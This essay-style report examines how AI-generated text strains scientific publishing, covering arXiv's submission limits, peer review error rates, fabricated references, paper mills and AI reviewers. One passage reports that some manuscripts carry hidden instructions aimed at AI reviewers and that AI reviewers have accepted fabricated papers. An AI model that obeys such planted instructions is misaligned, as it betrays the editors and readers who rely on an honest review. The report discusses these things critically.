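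AI does not always improve scientific prose. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, while the writing has got worse.

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a growing workload could lower the standard of review. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement based on superficial signs of merit. If x is the share of authors who aim mainly for acceptance and y is the share of quick reviews, then

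author's gain from aiming for acceptance = a + b·y

reviewer's gain from a quick review = c + d·x

The constants a and c are negative, so when x and y are low, authors do better with exploratory research and reviewers do better with careful review. The constants b and d are positive because quick reviews favor safe work and a large volume of safe work makes careful review more tiring. With a = −2 and b = 5, for example, authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are quick. With c = −3 and d = 5, reviewers do better with quick reviews once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance.

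Good habits reinforce each other below both thresholds, and bad habits do the same above both. A conference above both can keep processing papers while contributing less to discovery, and no single author or reviewer gains by behaving differently. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning rather than a forecast. They used illustrative numbers, so the model cannot show where any real conference falls.

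### arXiv's limit of two submissions a month

arXiv's growth illustrates the strain on moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The earlier doubling took eight years and the later one took two. The submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number of volunteer moderators at about 300, which works out at roughly 135 submissions each that month.

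arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. Its complaint, as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media, is that many of the new submissions do not meet them. It describes "thin papers of narrow scope", dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors send in large numbers of low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

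Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Moderators could already restrict very prolific submitters at their own discretion. Boboris calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Submissions rose again in the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose only 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,360. The limit did not reduce the total. It may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell.

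Cutts reports that several journals and conferences now also limit submissions in some way, and that the Center for Open Science paused submissions to its OSF Preprints server in August 2025.

### Penalties and disclosure

arXiv also penalises authors who submit AI output without checking it. Under a policy announced in May 2026, an author can lose access for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of this. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives examples, such as hallucinated references and a leftover note that tells the author to fill in a table with real numbers. After the year is over, arXiv accepts the author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

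Dietterich argues that if authors did not check the model's output, readers "can't trust anything in the paper". The inference is sensible, but the rule can only catch authors who leave obvious traces. It will miss an author who runs a reference checker and deletes the model's remarks, even if half of the reported numbers come from the wrong experiment.

Enforcing arXiv's ban is another problem. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain hallucinated references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few, the risk may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more favourable, seeing the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills and noting that honest authors can appeal.

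Since 2023, large publishers such as Springer Nature and Elsevier have refused to accept a language model as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and have required authors to declare substantial use of AI, though generally not its use to correct spelling and grammar. But an author who wants to hide the use of AI can leave out the declaration, and an editor has no dependable way to prove that AI was used.

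### Objections to the limits

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's limit mostly misses the people who cause the problem. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to wait, as does a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis, although neither has flooded arXiv. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so one moderator's questionable rejection can use up half of an author's monthly allowance.

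Organised groups can easily get round the limit because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide submissions among co-authors. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same.

The limit still allows 24 submissions a year, which is more than most researchers write, so for many honest authors it will cause a delay of a few weeks. The objection is stronger for prolific authors who submit their own work. A rule aimed at repeat offenders would spare them, but moderators, who are short of time, would first have to identify the offenders. Avasthi also notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while total submissions doubled, which is an argument for limiting only that category.

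Avasthi also objects to the complaint about thin papers, because a negative result or a small change to a method can save another laboratory months of work, and preprint servers exist partly so that researchers can share such things early. This is right about narrow papers, which can make a specific and useful contribution, but it doesn't justify papers that make none. Avasthi proposes giving faster treatment to papers that link their claims to data, code and version histories, because honest researchers have these anyway and fabricating them convincingly takes effort.

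Screening papers with an AI-text detector would do considerable harm at this scale, even if the detector were very accurate. If people wrote 30,000 of September's submissions and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, arXiv would have falsely accused people of using AI in 300 papers that month. The real error rate on current papers is unknown because no one has a large set of them whose origin is certain. Elazar and Antoniak used their detectors only to estimate shares, and they warn that an AI label can be wrong and can stigmatise authors who used AI for legitimate help with English.

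*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and policies and finds that safeguards in general can have the same problem, shifting work, errors and risks onto other people instead of removing them. It also finds much less evidence on how authors adapt to new rules than on the growth in submissions, so it is too early to say which of these measures work.

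### What human reviewers catch

Peer reviewers miss most of the errors in a paper, and did so long before ChatGPT. When researchers planted errors in manuscripts, reviewers found about a quarter to a third of them. Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers with nine major errors each, and the reviewers found an average of about three or slightly fewer per paper.

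Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If each of three reviewers independently finds 30% of the errors, together they find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that one expert overlooks is often hard for the others to see.

A careful reader could also find the planted errors in the manuscript, but many errors in AI agents' papers can't be detected that way, since a number from the wrong run can look normal. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Luo and colleagues (2026) of how well an automated auditor could detect hidden faults in AI-generated research, such as a result selected after the fact. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time when it also had the files from the work. A human reviewer with only the manuscript is likely to face the same obstacle.

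Most non-existent references seem to survive both moderation and journal review, although anyone could look them up. Checking references has traditionally been the author's job. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that the publication system assumes authors have checked their own work first, and that no amount of later review can replace this step. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent over a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Many authors evidently do check, but the survey does not measure how well.

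### AI reviewers

AI could help with the reviewing workload, and conferences have begun to use it. Wang and colleagues mention a large trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The evidence on how well AI reviewers perform has changed quickly.

In 2025, the SPOT benchmark tested AI models on published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were known errors. An editor using it would have had to read about 15 false alarms for each known error.

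A 2026 study was much more favourable. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite measure of review quality, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. A composite score can reward qualities other than finding errors, so 60.0% is not the share of errors GPT-5.2 finds, and it is not directly comparable with the SPOT result, which counted specific known errors. The study shows that AI reviews can now compete with good human ones, and more capable models have come out since.

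AI reviewers are less good at recognising new ideas. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Shin and colleagues, in which language models focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts did. They also cite Machado's (2026) study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. People were more likely to select proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was no more likely to select them. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

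Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without improving their research. Liu and colleagues describe work in which rewriting a paper more persuasively changed its score but not its content. Wang and colleagues report that some public manuscripts contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers. In the MLReplicate test, people gave mostly unfavourable ratings to the ten papers that had passed automated review.

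An AI reviewer may therefore be most useful for checking calculations, methods and references, while people judge whether the work matters. This division would do little about papers that are correct but contain nothing new, because their methods can pass a technical check and a person still has to spend time identifying them.

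## Whether the scientific record is at risk: the argument and its objections

The argument that AI-generated writing endangers the scientific record has four premises:

1. Generated text contains errors that are hard to see, such as a real number reported for the wrong experiment.
2. Enough of it gets published to matter, because language models write a substantial share of new papers and reviewers miss most errors.
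3. People and machines rely on the errors before anyone corrects them.
4. The result is worse than what human error and fraud already cause.

The first two have good support, although much of the evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced. The third and fourth are more doubtful.

The damage can take three forms. Misinformation is false content, whatever the writer intended, such as an invented reference that an author accepts without checking. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive, such as an invented trial that a paper mill sells. Dilution is the addition of true but useless content, such as an accurate summary of a topic that ten reviews already cover. The four premises are about errors, so they don't cover dilution.

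### From papers to guidelines and government reports

In medicine, a systematic review gathers the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. The groups that write treatment guidelines rely on both, so one bad trial can affect the advice given to doctors who have never heard of the trial.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials into systematic reviews and guidelines. They found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of the trials in a meta-analysis, and recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials. This changed the direction of the combined effect in 8.4% of the recalculated meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 reviews with distorted conclusions appeared in 157 guideline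 documents.

One of these reviews compared drugs for nausea after surgery. Its 19 trials together suggested that nausea was 36% more common with droperidol than with granisetron. After the team removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and those showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline relied on the review but did not use this result. It did, however, cite meta-analyses to support its statement that the safety of such drugs was well established. All eight of the review's trials on dizziness as a side effect of droperidol had been retracted, which left no evidence on that point.

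The study therefore shows that bad trials distorted the evidence behind guidelines, but not how many recommendations would have been different or whether any patient came to harm. Its estimate that one retracted trial affects about three reviews applies only to the 312 trials that any meta-analysis used, and excludes the other 1,018, which affected none.

Correction was slow. Half of the trials stayed in the literature for more than 21 months before retraction, and 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites evidence that only 5% of affected reviews were corrected.

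Later research has also relied on articles from paper mills. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 reviews in the life sciences and found that 299 of them (0.15%) used retracted paper-mill articles as evidence. A US federal rule of January 2023, which added uterine cancer to the conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks, cited one of the 299. Tang and Cai showed that the reviews used bad articles but did not assess whether this changed any review's conclusions. They could count only articles that journals had already retracted, so the true share is probably higher.

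Neither study was about AI, so the argument that AI errors will reach guidelines in the same way is an inference, though a reasonable one. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team behind the Lancet audit is worried because review articles had more fabricated references than other papers. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that fabricated citations "may distort" clinical recommendations.

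A non-existent reference is unlikely to affect a meta-analysis, however, because it has no data to combine, and anyone who tries to extract its results will discover that there is no paper. The danger to meta-analyses comes from complete generated papers with invented data. Non-existent references can do more damage in reviews that argue in prose, where a claim may have only a sentence and a citation to support it.

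The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report of May 2025, on chronic disease in children, cited more than 500 studies, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of them did not exist. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* adds that The New York Times found two more, and that officials removed from many citations a tag that OpenAI's software is known to leave. The White House press secretary would not say whether staff had used AI.

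NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist* reports that the White House replaced all seven references within hours. Two of the replacements were real studies by the same authors, and the other five were completely different works, including a newspaper article. A spokesperson said the substance of the report remained the same. If so, the report's claims cannot have rested on the original references.

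The executive director of the American Public Health Association said the MAHA report could not be used for any policymaking, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. The case shows that false references can get into a document meant to guide national policy, but not that they changed a policy.

### From papers to chatbots and back

Errors can also spread through software that reads papers. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. To make the hoax easy to spot, they thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the preprints and stated in at least one that the entire paper was made up.

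By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions about eyelid colour that did not mention the disease. Some scientists also cited the preprints, evidently without reading them.

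The experiment shows that a false claim in a preprint can reach the public within months. But the team chose an easy case, since no accurate text about the invented word existed to contradict the hoax. The team also tested chatbots from 2024, and there are no reports of harm to patients.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds technical but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns into the phrase. It later appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

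Snoswell and his co-authors gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source of the error is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

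This is good evidence that a model can learn a scanning error and repeat it, but weak evidence that a model put the phrase into any of the 22 papers. A mistranslation explains the phrase in the earliest of them, and a snippet from the papers where the phrase originated is the prompt most likely to make a model produce it.

The publishers responded inconsistently. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Springer Nature retracted one of the papers over several concerns, and MDPI changed the phrase in another to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier defended the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, but later issued a correction. A wrong name for a microscope does not necessarily make a result wrong, so this too is a case of exposure.

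In a third case, generated papers have invented authors. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked language models to make up experts and found that the same names recurred. When asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers. When asked for a pair, it often gave her a colleague called Marcus Chen, and was far more likely to do so than later Claude models.

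The researchers then searched Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can upload a paper and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals also use. They found 1,655 records that claimed to come from two journals that do not exist. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

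Real people have these names, so a name alone is not proof. The 77 papers are also less than 5% of the total, and the evidence about the rest is their non-existent journals and false dates. Systematic backdating is hard to explain as carelessness, so these records look like disinformation.

Automated reference checks can also miss these papers. A citation to one would lead to a real record with a DOI, so a program that checks only whether a work exists would accept it.

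It is less clear that anyone relies on the papers. Brzozowski and Chung show that scholarly search services can collect such records, but not that researchers use them. One suspicious profile on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, listed 35 papers and no citations. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the names are now feeding back into training data (Maiberg, 2026, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*). He expects this to make it harder to tell which model wrote a text.

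The third premise is therefore partly established. Errors travel along these routes, and retracted trials have distorted medical evidence. For errors that came from a language model, the cases show exposure but no measured harm. Some harm may have gone untraced because tracing it takes so much work. Recalculating the meta-analyses took a team of more than 60 people.

### The errors people already make

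Whether AI makes matters worse depends on how bad they were before. The table compares human error rates with the closest figures for AI.

| Error | Human or earlier rate | Closest figure for AI | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real source does not support the claim | 16.9% of citations in medical texts, 8.0% seriously | 6% and 22% of claims by two research tools | Rough |
| The cited work does not exist | About 4 per 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 | 57 per 10,000 in early 2026 | Good, but both periods mix human and AI writing |
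| Repeating the analysis gives a different result | 46% of 143 social science papers | 18 of 60 papers by five AI systems | Loose |
| A p-value does not match its own test | About half of psychology papers | None | None |
| A number does not match the experiment's files | None | 85 of 135 papers by AI agents | None |

The first figure for human writers comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which combined 46 studies of about 32,000 citations. A serious error is a claim that the source does not support at all, such as a statement about a disease that the cited paper never mentions. A minor error might turn "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into "42 patients". The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so language models can have had little effect on them. The error rate did not improve over that period.

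Some of the AI figures are higher than the human one and some are lower. The comparison is too rough to rank people and machines, because the AI figures describe raw output, whereas most of the human citations had been through peer review, and the studies defined errors differently. It does show that citations were already unreliable before chatbots. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, had warned long before then that cited sources could be misquoted and "occasionally even imaginary", a remark that opens *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*.

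Non-existent references provide the best comparison over time, because the Lancet audit applied one method to the same archive throughout. The rate of such references rose more than twelvefold from its 2023 level.

The psychology figure comes from statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, which psychologists usually report. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. For example, a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.036. A paper that reports 0.026 instead is inconsistent, and one that reports 0.06 is grossly inconsistent, because the error moves the result across the usual threshold of 0.05.

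Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers with these p-values had at least one that was inconsistent, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. These rates are per paper, so the share of inconsistent p-values is much lower.

The results for the psychology papers and the agents' papers are not directly comparable, because the two checks look for different things. Statcheck tests whether a paper's numbers agree with each other, while the audits of agents tested whether the numbers agreed with the files behind them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that those files are unavailable in conventional publishing. Without them, nobody knows how often doctoral students copy a number from the wrong run.

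The closest substitute is to repeat the analysis on the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried this for a sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. The original authors had made data available for only 24%. The team assessed 143 papers and reproduced the reported result precisely for 53.6% of them and at least approximately for 73.5%. An agent's files are often complete, so its errors are easier to discover than a person's, which may make agents look worse than people.

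A correct analysis can still produce a finding that does not replicate. Karolinska Institutet (2026) describes a related project in which researchers tested 164 published results from the social and behavioural sciences with new data and obtained a similar result for 49%. No equivalent figure exists for papers by AI agents.

### Paper mills

The human baseline also includes fraud by paper mills, which mass-produce manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Many probably work from templates, changing the name of a gene or a cancer and keeping most of the sentence the same. They may send one manuscript to several journals at once until one accepts it.

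The mills also depend on people inside publishing. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, describe brokers who place papers in journals, including one whose website listed the journals in which it could guarantee publication. At the journal PLOS ONE, the team identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns, or 0.25% of all its editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The team used retractions to identify the editors, which partly explains that contrast, but it less easily explains why 25 of the 45 had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted.

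Paper mills were growing fast before chatbots existed. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognise titles and abstracts that resemble those of retracted paper-mill articles. The model flagged 261,245 of 2.6 million cancer papers, or 9.9%. *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, by Lacsina, reports that the flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 16% by 2022. ChatGPT cannot have caused that rise, because it came out at the end of 2022.

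A flagged paper may be genuine. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers, for instance, about half of the 261,245 papers it flagged could be genuine. The trend in flags is more informative than the total, although a change in how honest researchers write could also contribute to it.

Richardson's team calculated that the number of suspicious papers per year doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers doubles every 15 (The New York Times, 2025). If both trends lasted six years, suspicious papers would increase 16-fold and all papers by about a third. Some of the measured growth may come from people searching harder. Suspected paper-mill output has also doubled more than twice as fast as corrective measures, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025).

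Language models make text cheaper for paper mills and remove the repeated templates that help identify their papers. But text was already cheap, and language models don't replace the cooperative editors that some mills need. AI probably makes the paper-mill problem worse, though nobody has separated its effect from the growth that was already under way.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Generated writing has clearly made one kind of error more common, and for the others the evidence is either mixed or missing. A weaker premise would be enough for concern, namely that AI adds errors to a record that already corrects few of them. How much it adds depends more on accuracy than on volume:

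share of papers with an uncorrected error = error rate − (corrections / papers)

Suppose 10% of a field's 1,000 papers contain a serious error and journals correct 5 of them, leaving 9.5% of the field's papers with uncorrected errors. If AI raises output to 1,500 papers of the same quality and journals still correct only 5, that share rises to 9.7%. If output stays at 1,000 but the error rate rises to 15%, the share rises to 14.5%. When journals correct so few errors, the accuracy of what authors submit matters far more than whether journals can keep up with the volume.

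### Language help

Many researchers use AI only to improve their English. When reviewers judge research partly by its prose, a scientist who thinks in Farsi or Mandarin has a disadvantage unrelated to the study. AI help reduces that disadvantage without the cost of a professional editor. It may also benefit readers, because a clear methods section is easier to check and a sound result is less likely to be rejected for its grammar.

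This is a good objection to treating all AI-assisted papers as suspect. It is harder to say whether language help accounts for most AI use, because detectors cannot distinguish a polished draft from a generated one.

Language help can still change a claim, and the researchers who benefit most from it may be the least likely to notice the change in English. Good language help should prevent mistakes like the Farsi mix-up over "vegetative", but a model that had learned the phrase could just as easily have inserted it.

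Restrictions can also affect the wrong people. The program that screened cancer papers flagged 36% of those from Chinese institutions. Scancar and colleagues knew it might treat Chinese authors' English as a sign of fraud, so they included papers from China and Taiwan among the examples of genuine research. But only 5% of those examples came from mainland China, so some bias may remain. A journal that rejected every flagged paper could turn away many honest researchers.

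For the same reason, checks on references and data are fairer than checks on style. They can catch a fraudulent author who writes perfect English without failing an honest author whose English is imperfect.

### Whether a false reference makes a finding false

A finding can be correct even if the paper reporting it cites sources carelessly. If a trial measured blood pressure correctly, an invented reference in its introduction does not change the measurement. Medicine has made progress for decades even though about one in six citations in human-written papers is inaccurate, which supports this objection.

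The objection is much weaker for review articles and policy reports, which have no data of their own, so the official defence of the MAHA report is unconvincing. The report's claims about children's health could be true, but readers cannot judge them without the studies behind them. According to the BMJ, several researchers whose work the report accurately cited also said their results did not support its conclusions.

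A false reference also justifies a closer look at the rest of the paper, though not the assumption that the finding is false.

### Using AI to find old errors

AI can also help clean up the record. The Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million articles every week for known signs of fraud or misused AI, including "vegetative electron microscopy". Lacsina reports that three journals are testing the program that screened the cancer papers. The large audits of references would have been impossible by hand. If such tools find more old errors than AI-generated text adds, AI could leave the record better than it was.

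So far, the main obstacle is that errors often go uncorrected after someone finds them. Publishers had yet to act on nearly all the affected papers in the Lancet audit, and few systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction. Better detection will not help much unless editors act on it. Tools that search for known phrases also miss errors that nobody has yet recognised.

Gusev and Bernal Neira object more generally that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that later models have often overcome such limitations within months. This is a good reason not to assume that error rates from 2024 apply to papers written today.

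But even if every new model were perfectly accurate, the errors in papers written with older ones would remain. An article written with a 2024 model keeps its invented references until a journal corrects it, and later authors and models can go on reading it.

### Accurate papers that add little

Greater accuracy would not solve dilution, and might increase it by making publishable papers easier to produce. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 papers are useful. A researcher with time to read 50, chosen at random, would find about 5 useful ones. Adding 1,000 accurate but empty papers to the field would cut that to 2 or 3.

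Search engines, citations and colleagues' advice help researchers avoid empty papers, so the real loss is smaller than it would be if they chose at random. But these guides are imperfect. Lacsina cites a report in Nature that suspected paper-mill articles on cancer attract significantly more citations than legitimate ones, so relying on citation counts may lead researchers to them.

The usual remedies, retraction and fact-checking, do not address papers that are accurate but unnecessary, because being unnecessary is not grounds for retraction and a fact-checker will find no errors.

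Useful papers can cause a similar shortage of attention. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that nobody can ignore their agents' unreviewed output, because it is "not noise". An editor can reject an obviously empty manuscript in minutes, but a plausible proof or a possible new result needs a proper review. If agents produce many more of these, even good work could wait a long time for someone to confirm it.
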